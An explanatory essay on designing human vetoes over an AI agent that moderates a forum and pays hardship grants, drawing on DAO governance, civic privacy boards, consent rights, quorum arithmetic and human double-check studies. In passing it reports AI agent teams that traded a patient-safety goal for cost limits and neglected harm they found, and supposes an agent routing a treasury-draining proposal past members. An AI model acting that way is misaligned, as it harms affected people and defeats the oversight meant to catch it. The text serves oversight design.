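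Even a narrow veto gives an observer a stake in the decisions they would otherwise review. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that a data protection officer has a conflict of interest if another part of their job is to determine why and how the organisation processes personal data, because they would be checking their own decisions. If an observer has vetoed 30 suspensions and let 200 through, somebody else should audit both sets of decisions.

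## Community leaders and elected councils as holders

The association's committee has a claim to a veto that its moderators and legal observer lack, because the members elected it and have to live with what the agent does. The members lose money if the agent wastes the hardship fund, and they have to follow any bad rule that the agent drafts and the committee adopts. This claim rests on what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. The claim is strongest where the law leaves the members a choice, as it does over how to share out the grants.

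### Who speaks for the community

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that whom a decision affects depends partly on what people decide, so nobody can list the voters beforehand. He argued that the principle of giving everyone affected a say, taken seriously, would give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. Organisations avoid this by giving the vote to a fixed group, such as paid-up members, but that group may not match the people affected. Suppose the agent proposes closing a forum section that 60 deaf members use. Most of the other 3,940 members would never notice, so a committee that answers to the majority has little reason to refuse.

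Low turnout makes an elected body easier to capture. If only 200 of the 4,000 members vote, 101 people acting together can win any seat that a simple majority decides. In DAOs, where votes usually come with tokens, power is often concentrated before anyone votes. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found that the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power in 39 DAOs, 81.3% of its sample. Many DAOs let members delegate their votes to somebody more active, but according to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), delegation often makes the inequality worse.

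Elected leaders may also lack the technical knowledge to see what a proposal does. Tornado Cash's members, for example, overlooked a hidden function in one. Not every leader needs to read code if someone they trust can read it for them and others can check that person's work.

### A council that could only cancel

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) lets people use a readable name, such as alice.eth, in place of a long blockchain address. It is governed by a DAO in which each token carries one vote, but the vote counts only if the token's owner has delegated it to themselves or someone else. By 2024, the DAO's treasury was growing while the share of delegated tokens was falling. In *[EP 5.13] [Executable] Security Council*, the proposal that set up the council, alextnetto.eth warned that an attacker could buy control of the DAO for less than the treasury was worth.

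The ENS DAO approved the council in July 2024. The council's only power was to cancel a proposal during the two-day timelock after a vote, which took any four of its eight members. After two years, anyone could trigger a function that ended this power. The veto was meant for emergencies, such as a proposal that broke the ENS constitution, or one that went against the DAO's interests but that voters had a financial motive to pass. The text also allowed vetoes in "similar cases", which left the limits unclear.

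The council's limits became a serious problem in June 2026. Katherine Wu, chief operating officer of ENS Labs, the company that develops ENS, proposed moving the DAO's working funds, tokens and endowment to a foundation. ENS Labs would have two of the five seats on the foundation's board. According to The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal*, ENS co-founder Nick Johnson then delegated his tokens to himself to support the plan. His estimated 3.26 million votes were about half of all those delegated. Council member Brantly Millegan called the plan "treasury capture" and said he would prepare a veto.

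In *[6.45] Renewal of the Security Council*, the forum thread on extending the council's term, Johnson replied that a properly approved proposal was not an attack unless it violated the constitution. He promised to vote against any council with a member who had threatened to veto such a proposal. Another participant answered that the council's written grounds did call for judging voters' motives, and that the council existed partly for cases where the majority was wrong.

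Renewal passed a non-binding vote, in which Johnson abstained. The binding vote opened on 29 June, and Johnson voted no. ENS DAO's *[6.48][Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (2026) records the final result as 3.86 million votes against and 1.14 million in favour. Without Johnson's estimated 3.26 million votes, renewal would have passed by about 1.14 million to 0.6 million. His votes were enough to defeat it even if every other voter had supported it. His tokens were only about 3% of the 100 million in existence, but holders of about 95% did not take part.

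### The successor and its limits

Within hours of Johnson's vote, Wu published *[Draft] [Social] Proposal for a New Security Council*. It would raise the threshold from four signatures to five, require candidates to publicly accept a narrower mandate, and bar anyone whose past statements contradicted that mandate. Members would also have to sign an agreement with the ENS Foundation, and the DAO could remove those who exceeded their mandate.

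Fourteen candidates stood in July. Voters ranked them along with an option called "none below", and nobody could take a seat without beating that option head to head, as katherine.eth (2026), in *[EP 6.50] [Social] Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, explains. Johnson won a seat, as did three others from the original eight. ENS (2026) announced on 20 July that the DAO had activated the new council, whose term runs until 16 July 2028. It may cancel a proposal that does any of the following:

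- breaks a specific article of the ENS constitution
- pays treasury assets to somebody who gained the right to them through fraud, stolen credentials or a flaw in the voting system
- changes core software after a vote won through bribery, vote buying or a flash loan, with documentary evidence that the council publishes
- passes only because of votes acquired by fraud, secret coordination or other means not generally open to the public
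- moves a large part of the treasury to an account that does not answer to the DAO, technically or legally, except as reasonable pay for services it has authorised.

Each limit on the council protects against a different misuse of the veto, but leaves a gap.

| Limit | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The council can only cancel | Members taking money or passing their own proposals | A hijacked council could block everything, including its own removal |
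| Five of eight must sign | A minority using the veto in a policy dispute | Four members may recognise an attack and be unable to stop it |
| Listed grounds | Vetoes of decisions that are merely unpopular | The members still judge whether a proposal fits the list |
| Signed agreements and removal | Members knowingly exceeding their mandate | The agreement is with a foundation whose powers may be in dispute |
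| Expiry in July 2028 | A permanent or hijacked council | The DAO loses its protection if voters reject a renewal |

The rejected renewal plan would also have barred any four signers from living under the same legal jurisdiction, so that no single country's courts could force a veto.

None of these limits stops a dominant voter from choosing the people meant to restrain him. A critic in *Discussion*, the forum thread on Wu's draft, objected to rewriting the council's mandate during the dispute, but did not accuse Johnson of bad faith. The critic wanted to renew the old council first and discuss reforms later. Johnson's side was also reasonably concerned that a veto holder who threatens to block an ordinary policy can take over decisions that belong to the voters.

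Johnson does not fully control the new council. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* notes that one member, Alex Netto, had been among the sharpest critics of giving the Foundation and ENS Labs more power, so the ban on contrary statements did not keep out every opponent. But if Johnson refuses to sign a veto, five of the other seven members must sign it.

The list of grounds did not settle the original argument either. The Defiant's *ENS Tokenholders Hand Endowment Control to a Staffed Foundation* reports that voters later gave a foundation control of the endowment by 1.27 million votes to 480,690. Johnson's estimated votes exceed that combined total, so he can't have cast them all for or against. Council member Alex Van de Sande voted no after decoding the instructions, and argued that they removed the DAO from the chain of control. Under the last ground on the list,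 a veto would depend on whether the foundation was still legally accountable to the DAO, which reading the code can't establish.

In the renewal thread, participants also disagreed about whether a veto should depend on who is behind a proposal. One asked how people would see the foundation plan if BlackRock, the asset manager, held the deciding votes. Another replied that it mattered who had built ENS and where their long-term interests lay. Reputation is a fair reason to vote for a plan, especially one that relies on promises, but a poor reason to exempt it from a veto, because members find it harder to challenge a trusted insider than a stranger.

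### Oakland's privacy commission

Some American cities have civilian boards that review surveillance technology before the police can use it. The best documented is in Oakland, California. Policing Project's *Oakland Prioritizes Front End Accountability on Privacy and Surveillance* traces the board to a campaign against the expansion of a city surveillance centre. In 2016 the city council created a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers, including technologists and lawyers, and in 2018 the council required departments to bring new surveillance technology to the commission first.

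The commission recommends that the council, which makes the final decision, adopt, change or reject a department's policy for using the technology. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, the department can go to the council anyway, so the commission can't block a purchase by delaying.

One of the commission's early successes was a general rule rather than the refusal of a specific request. In 2019, two commissioners proposed banning the city's use of facial recognition (CityLab, 2019), and the council adopted the ban that year. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) added bans on other biometric surveillance and on predictive policing software. The facial recognition ban was probably easier to pass because it was pre-emptive, so no department had to give up a system it was about to buy.

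The commission had more trouble with technology the police already used. The Oaklandside's *Some question whether Oakland's privacy commission is working* (2021) reported that Brian Hofer, a founding commissioner, was suing to make the police hand over records about their licence plate readers. A reviewer who relies on the department under review for information can do little if the department withholds it.

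In October 2025, the commission voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million plan to expand the police camera network. The plan included a two-year contract with Flock Safety for 290 licence plate cameras and a shared database that would also include footage from private cameras. Opponents feared that federal agencies would use the data to find immigrants. Hofer and another commissioner resigned soon afterwards over what they saw as a growing emphasis on mass surveillance, Local News Matters reported. A council committee then split 2–2, which seemed to send the plan back for changes, but another committee scheduled it for a full vote.

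The council approved the plan 7–1 in December, overriding the commission's refusal. According to Piedmont Exedra, the council added safeguards against sharing data with other states and required five independent audits during the contract. The commission's refusal may have helped to secure these conditions. Requiring a two-thirds majority to override the commission would not have changed the outcome.

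The council, unlike the commission, is elected, and its decision had some community support. One councilmember said he supported the cameras because residents and business owners in his district wanted them, and 145 people spoke at the final meeting, on both sides. The police credited the cameras with a fall in carjackings from 40 a month to 24, although a violence-prevention programme might also have helped. The commission was better placed to examine the privacy risks, but it had no special authority to decide how residents should weigh them against crime.

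The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission still influences policy. In June 2026 it unanimously supported changes to the rules on licence plate readers, according to its *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commissions Agenda* (2026). It also asked the police to report on how well the wider sharing of data with two other city departments worked. An advisory body can add conditions and make a decision more public, but it can't protect people from a determined majority.

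### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to refuse, because their rights to their land and to self-government often predate the state that wants to use the land. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, refers to their free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody has coerced or manipulated them, prior if they give it before the project begins, and informed if they have the relevant facts in a form they can use.

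Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, governments may not relocate indigenous peoples without their free, prior and informed consent. For mines and other projects on their land, governments must consult them "in order to obtain" that consent. Governments and indigenous organisations disagree about whether this wording amounts to a veto. The declaration is not a treaty, so its force depends largely on national laws and courts.

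Village assemblies in India's Niyamgiri Hills stopped a company from mining bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. In 2013 the Supreme Court let the assemblies decide whether the mine would violate villagers' religious and other rights. All 12 assemblies that met rejected the mine, and the environment ministry refused permission in 2014. The case rested on Indian forest law rather than the UN declaration. It also shows how much depends on who counts as the community, because the state government had chosen those 12 villages from more than 100 in the hills.

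In Canada, the Federal Court of Appeal cancelled the government's approval of the Trans Mountain pipeline expansion in 2018. It found that officials had mostly recorded First Nations' concerns without seriously responding to them. The government consulted again and approved the project in 2019. The same court upheld that approval in 2020, ruling that the duty to consult did not give the objectors a veto. The expanded pipeline opened in 2024.

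Another Canadian pipeline, Coastal GasLink, divided Indigenous leaders. The company signed agreements with all 20 elected First Nations councils along the route, but hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en people refused their consent. They argued that the elected councils, which exist under a Canadian statute, had authority over reserves but not over the wider territory. The company built the pipeline. When two groups of leaders claim to speak for the same community, a developer can treat the consent of whichever group agrees as enough.

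Members of an online association don't automatically deserve the same veto as an indigenous people, because they can usually leave and have no comparable claim to land. But the three conditions are a useful test of any community's approval. If the agent tells 40 applicants that they will receive grants before the committee approves them, the committee's consent is no longer prior. It also isn't entirely free, because refusing would mean breaking a promise.

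### Personal agents that vote for members

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed using AI to deal with low turnout (Rodrigues, 2026, *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*). Each member's personal AI agent, trained on their past messages and stated values, would vote on routine matters and refer key questions to that member. Cryptography would hide how each member voted, which would make bribery and intimidation harder. Agents could also bet on which proposals would pass, to reward useful proposals and discourage spam.

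Higher turnout would make an attack more expensive. If 20 million ENS tokens had voted on the council's renewal instead of 5 million, Johnson's share would have been about 16% instead of 65%. But the agents would not change how many votes anyone holds, so Johnson's agent would still control 3.26 million votes.

Some evidence suggests that AI can estimate what a group wants. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that when fewer than 30% of people were sampled, adding a language model's predictions gave a better estimate of collective preferences than the sample alone. However, predictions that are good on average can still be poor for some citizens. The thesis also warns that people who trust their agents may stop trying to understand what they are voting on, and that the personal information the agents need could be used to manipulate voters.

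A member's wishes and interests can also conflict, and an agent could follow either. For example, a member might vote to double every hardship grant even though the fund would then run out by June. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that researchers usually test AI representatives on whether they vote as the person would, and argues for also considering agents that act in the person's best interests. Such an agent might save the fund, but it would replace the member's judgement with its own. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, which promotes a rival voting system, objects that even a faithful agent interprets people's values when they could express them directly.

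Power could also gather in a few agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites experiments in which people delegated their votes two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the group did worse than if everyone had voted. It warns that one capable agent could collect votes from many users. Buterin's plan formally avoids this by giving each person their own agent, but thousands of agents built on the same model could still make the same mistake.

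The weakest part of the plan is that the agent decides which questions are important enough to pass to people. If it wrongly treats a proposal to empty the treasury as routine, the member never sees it. The association could reduce this risk by requiring that people decide any change to elections or to the committee's powers.

### Rules for an elected holder

The committee can weigh need and cost as it sees fit when it approves a grant, because the members elected it to do that. But it should be able to cancel something the members have voted for only on a short list of grounds, such as fraud in the vote or a payment that differs from the one they approved. "Against the interests of the association" is too broad, since it covers almost any policy the committee dislikes.

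The committee should publish the ground for its decision, the evidence and how each member voted, leaving out applicants' private details. It should also explain why it let a proposal through after someone formally asked for a veto, so that community members can hold it to account for failing to use a veto as well as for using one. Committee members should withdraw from cases about themselves, including the removal of posts that criticise them.

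Fixed terms let members replace a poor committee without proving misconduct. Electing half the seats each year would prevent one poorly attended vote from replacing the whole committee. Removing someone mid-term should require a vote of the members for a stated breach, such as a veto outside the listed grounds. If the committee itself could remove people, a majority could use that power to get rid of a dissenter.

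The committee must not be able to extend its own mandate, directly or through the agent. Under the rejected ENS contract, only a successful DAO vote could extend the council's term. The association's software needs the same protection, because a committee that can tell the agent to postpone the election can stay in office without changing any rule.

The members also have to be able to replace the committee without taking away its veto during a dispute. The association could apply changes to the veto's grounds or quorum only to proposals announced afterwards. If the committee's term ends while a proposal is pending, its power to veto that proposal could be extended automatically, once, for up to 14 days. Someone with a majority could still wait and try again under the new rules, but the other members would have time to notice and organise.

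## Dividing the power among several holders

The moderators, the legal observer and the committee each know things the others don't, so the association may want more than one of them to review a proposal. How much this helps depends on how many must agree, how well each judges, and whether they make the same mistakes.

### When any one reviewer can veto

Suppose n reviewers examine each proposal independently and any one of them can veto it. If each catches a share p of harmful proposals, a harmful one gets through only when all n miss it, so

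combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

False vetoes add up in the same way. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and its automated check caught 89%. Matching the check would take 16 such testers. If each of them also refused 5% of acceptable proposals, together they would refuse 56% of them.

The last column below uses the earlier example of an action with a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50.

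| Reviewers | Harmful proposals refused | Acceptable proposals refused | Expected value per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 4.00 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 5.0% | 4.23 |
| 2 | 25.4% | 9.8% | 4.39 |
| 5 | 51.9% | 22.6% | 4.56 |
| 8 | 68.9% | 33.7% | 4.42 |
| 16 | 90.4% | 56.0% | 3.48 |

Five reviewers give the best result, while 16 give a worse result than the agent alone, even without counting the time they spend. A single reviewer who caught 51.9% of harmful proposals and still refused only 5% of acceptable ones would raise the value to 6.14, so improving one reviewer can be worth more than adding four weak ones.

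### Quorums

A quorum can reduce false vetoes by requiring several people to refuse. For example, three independent reviewers might each refuse 80% of harmful proposals and 5% of acceptable ones. If it takes two refusals to block a proposal, they block a harmful one when exactly two refuse (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%) or all three do (0.8³ = 51.2%), for a total of 89.6%. The table shows the results for 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful.

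| Rule | Harmful proposals stopped, of 20 | Acceptable proposals refused, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 16 | 49 |
| Any one of three can block | 19.8 | 140 |
| Two of three must refuse | 17.9 | 7 |
| All three must refuse | 10.2 | 0.1 |

The two-of-three rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, because each reviewer is usually right about both kinds of proposal. The French mathematician Condorcet described this advantage of majority voting in 1785, and also showed that a majority does worse than a single voter when voters are usually wrong. Under the same rule, three reviewers as weak as Anthropic's testers would stop only 5% of harmful proposals.

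Requiring two of three people to approve an action has the same effect as letting any two of them block it, provided everyone answers. If one person is away and the other two disagree, the approval rule stops the action, while the veto rule lets it proceed.

Who counts towards the quorum also matters. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a payment rule with three possible signers: an AI assistant, the person it works for, and an underwriter who insures the deal. When the assistant requests the payment, it and one of the other two must sign. This formally requires two of three signatures, but an assistant will presumably sign what it has requested, so only one independent party has to agree.

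A quorum counted in votes rather than people may not divide power. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 38 decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) whose delegates together held enough votes to reach the quorum. In about two thirds of them, the largest delegate could reach it alone.

### Shared blind spots

The calculations so far treat reviewers' mistakes as unrelated. Suppose that 15% of harmful proposals look exactly like acceptable ones to all three reviewers, although each reviewer still catches 80% overall. If any one reviewer can block a proposal, they stop 87% of harmful proposals instead of 99%. If blocking requires two refusals, they stop 84% instead of 90%. When any one reviewer can block, a fourth and a fifth reviewer would each raise the share stopped by less than one percentage point, almost entirely by refusing acceptable-looking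 proposals that happened to be harmful.

If three committee members all read the same summary from the agent, they are likely to miss whatever it leaves out. The association would gain more by giving each member different evidence. For example, one could compare the account number with the landlord's demand while another looks for earlier grants to the same household.

### Why a second checker may check less

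People also make less effort when they share a task. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. If five people each independently had a 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act would be 84%, so the victim would be no safer with five listeners than with one.

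The same thing can happen when people supervise machines. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. Among other tasks, participants could check an automated system's diagnosis against the raw data in 144 cases. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 cases, while those who thought a partner shared the job checked 85. Each pair covered 125 cases between them, which was not reliably more than one person working alone. If each partner had checked as many cases as people did alone, and chosen them independently, the pair would have covered about 137.

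Individual feedback can restore the effort people lose when they share a task. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the task and expected only a team result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Those who expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone, and their teams had an advantage. This is another reason to score each reviewer's seeded tests separately.

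In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. Guards may share a weakness, leave the work to one another, or take more risks because they feel protected. Cymek and colleagues describe his calculation of what happens if each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. If one person detects 90% of problems and each added person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two people detect 94%, four detect 91% and five detect 83%.

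*Thinking about how many guards will do the job* replies that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and don't rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards. The same is true of reviewers, since an organisation can test how large the assumed drop in effort really is.

### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but the second nurse checked independently for only 36 of them (1%). For 92.5% of them, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the expected dose.

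Double-checking made no reliable difference to errors when the rules required it. When it was optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for the rest. Nurses who ask for a check may have a specific doubt and listen to the answer, but more careful nurses may also ask more often. The study can't show whether independent checks work, because nurses did so few of them.

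Other evidence is also thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, only three of good quality. One linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices responded in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should still use such checks judiciously.

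Even a useful check can take a lot of time. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. At 6.4 minutes per check, the average at the children's hospital, double-checking takes about 124 hours for each error avoided. That could be worthwhile for a drug that can kill, but not for a vitamin tablet.

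A second person can also miss a mistake they are looking at. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could still have caught. All of them reached the simulated patient, and in 14 cases the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without recognising the error.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The American two-person rule has the narrower purpose of keeping a lone individual from performing an incorrect or unauthorised act on a nuclear weapon, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013). Both people must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect such an act promptly.

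Launching a Minuteman missile requires votes from two separate two-person crews, as Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*. To send a vote, the two members of a crew must turn a key and three switches simultaneously. If one crew tries to block an authorised launch, several others can override it. The system therefore guards against both a crew that acts without orders and one that refuses them.

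These safeguards cover how crews carry out an order, but not whether the order is wise. Only the president could authorise a Minuteman launch, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. People also break the system's rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported two cases in 2013 in which crews left a launch centre's blast door open while one of the two members slept, although both had to be awake whenever it was open.

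The association could enforce dual approval by having its bank require two people to log in separately to release a large grant. That would stop one dishonest committee member from paying a friend, but it wouldn't ensure that either person had read the application.

### Naming one responsible agent

Teams of AI agents show a pattern that resembles diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine at building software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching 95% of cases and a spending limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between them. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built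 by single agents.

Agents in teams tested the whole system less often and were less likely to fix harm they had found. Peer review did not reliably help. Across the five models tested, naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points, and the two together by 32. The lead's advantage fell to about 6 points after adjustment for whether agents had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it, which suggests that the lead helped mainly by getting those steps done.

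These results concern AI agents, not people, and all five models were Claude models. The link between responsibility and safety was also weaker when the agents built a news recommender. Still, the association could easily try naming one person who must check the complete result, and the human studies of individual feedback give some reason to expect this to help.

### More vetoes, fewer changes

Dividing power among holders who want different things is different from having several reviewers look for the same kind of error. The political scientist George Tsebelis set out a theory of the first case in a 1995 article and his 2002 book *Veto Players*. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the existing policy. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, so adding a veto player can shrink the set of possible changes but never enlarge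 it.

Suppose the most the hardship fund can pay is €1,000, and each holder prefers whichever limit is closest to their ideal.

| Veto player added | Ideal limit | Limits they prefer to €1,000 | Limits that everyone so far prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | €1,600 | €1,000 to €2,200 | €1,000 to €2,200 |
| Moderators | €1,300 | €1,000 to €1,600 | €1,000 to €1,600 |
| Legal observer | €1,100 | €1,000 to €1,200 | €1,000 to €1,200 |

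A fourth veto player whose ideal is €1,400 would change nothing, because they would accept everything the others accept, but one whose ideal is €900 would block every increase. The outcome therefore depends on how far apart the veto players' ideals are, as well as on how many players there are.

These vetoes would stop an agent or a dishonest treasurer from raising the limit to €50,000, but they can also protect a bad rule if it suits one holder. If moderators could veto rule changes, for example, they could keep a rule that denies suspended members an appeal. A rule that nobody likes is easier to change. If the limit had been set at €100 by mistake, all three holders in the table would accept any increase up to €2,100.

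The association can reduce this entrenchment by making the agent's permissions expire after a year, so that anyone who wants to keep a permission has to win agreement again. It can also make restrictions easier to impose than to lift, for example by letting any one committee member lower the agent's spending limit but requiring four of the seven to raise it.

### Deadlock, override and appeal

Requiring agreement also risks deadlock. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) offers a rule for deciding on changes that AI systems propose. A change fails if anyone with a veto rejects it or if rejections reach a set number. Otherwise, it passes if it has enough approvals and is escalated if it doesn't. For example, suppose a case needs three approvals or three rejections to be settled. If five reviewers split two to two with one absent, the case goes to someone else instead of staying in the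 queue.

Absence can cause a deadlock even when nobody disagrees. If each of three people is reachable 90% of the time, all three are available for only 73% of decisions, but at least two are available for 97%. A quorum of two with a named deputy is therefore much more dependable than requiring all three to approve.

An override lets another body replace a holder's decision with its own. It suits questions of priority, such as whether to spend more on hardship grants, but a veto offers little protection if the people whose proposal was vetoed can override it by the same majority. Requiring a larger majority or a different body strengthens the veto. An override should not be available where the veto enforces the law.

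In an appeal, the person affected by a decision asks someone who wasn't involved to review it. An appeal can correct a mistaken refusal that no other holder has a reason to notice.

### Setting the goal and approving the result

If a treasurer tells an agent to cut hardship spending by 20% and then approves its list of refusals, the treasurer will probably judge the list by whether it saves the money and have little reason to ask whether the target was fair. Accountants separate such duties so that one person can't both order a payment and approve it.

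The person who set the goal knows what a vague instruction was meant to say, so they should review the agent's plan and answer questions, while somebody else decides whether to approve the result. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a related arrangement with agents that wrote consulting proposals. They added an ethics lead with authority over the team, outside the normal chain of delegation. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams with this lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. Human organisations would have to test this for themselves.

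### The association's completed design

The association can now fill in the settings for four of its agent's actions.

| Action | Trigger | Timing | If nobody answers | Holder | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a post | Any removal not covered by a spam rule | The agent hides the post at once and deletes it after seven days | Deletion goes ahead | Any one uninvolved moderator | Two other moderators, on appeal |
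| Permanent ban | Every proposed ban | After the member has had seven days to reply | No ban | One uninvolved moderator and one committee member, who must both agree | An outside reviewer, on the member's appeal |
| Grant | Any payment above €300 and any refusal | After the agent's checks, just before payment or refusal | Neither happens, and a deputy takes over after 48 hours | Two committee members who did not set the agent's goals, who must both agree | Committee members not yet involved, on the applicant's appeal |
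| Rule change | Every change to the association's rules | Members vote on the exact text, which takes effect 14 days later | No change | The members, by majority with at least 300 votes in favour | The committee for fraud in the vote, or the legal observer for a clear breach of law |

**Removing a post.** Leaving obvious spam to a standing rule saves the moderators' time for harder cases. Hiding a post at once limits the harm it can do, and the week before deletion gives its author time to complain. If no moderator responds, the deletion has to go ahead, because otherwise abuse would reappear whenever the volunteers were busy. One moderator is enough to restore a post because that is usually easy to undo. Sending appeals to two others keeps one moderator's friendship or grudge from settling the matter. The strongest alternative is to leave the post up until moderators approve its removal,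 which the association should do for posts about elections, the committee or the moderators, because hiding one for a week could do lasting damage to a debate.

Permanent bans are rare and serious enough for people to consider every one. Moderators can use temporary suspensions in the meantime, so there is time to hear the member's reply, which may reveal facts missing from the log, and an unanswered request for a ban can safely mean no ban. The moderator knows the forum and the committee member has a mandate from the members, so they are less likely to overlook the same things than two people from the same group. The outside reviewer has no earlier decision to defend. The strongest alternative is a panel of three in which two must agree. It would block fewer justified bans and cope better with absences, but it would make a wrongful ban easier, so it suits a forum where serious abuse is common.

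The €300 threshold for approving grants limits the committee's work, while smaller payments keep their 48-hour veto window and monthly cap. Refusals need approval at any amount because a wrongly refused applicant may never complain. Approvers decide just before payment so that their decision covers the final amount and account number. If an approver doesn't respond, the software passes the case to a deputy, because silence shouldn't count as approval and a tenant can't wait indefinitely. If 20 applications a month each take two people ten minutes, the committee spends less than seven hours a month on them. With one member setting the agent's goals and two deciding, at least three of the seven remain to hear an appeal even if a deputy has stepped in. The strongest alternative is one approver followed by a 48-hour window in which any other member can object. It halves the routine work but protects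 the fund only if somebody reads the announcements.

**Rule change.** People decide every rule change because even a small edit can shift power. They vote on the exact text so that nobody can alter it afterwards, and the 14 days give the committee and the legal observer time to check the vote and the law. If members don't respond, the rules stay the same, so the agent can't rewrite them while members are inattentive. The minimum applies to votes in favour rather than turnout because opponents could defeat a turnout minimum by not voting. The vote can be overruled only on narrow grounds, so the members keep the final say on policy. The strongest alternative is to let the elected committee adopt rule changes. It would act faster and probably study each draft more closely, which makes it a good choice for technical rules, but it could loosen the limits on its own power.
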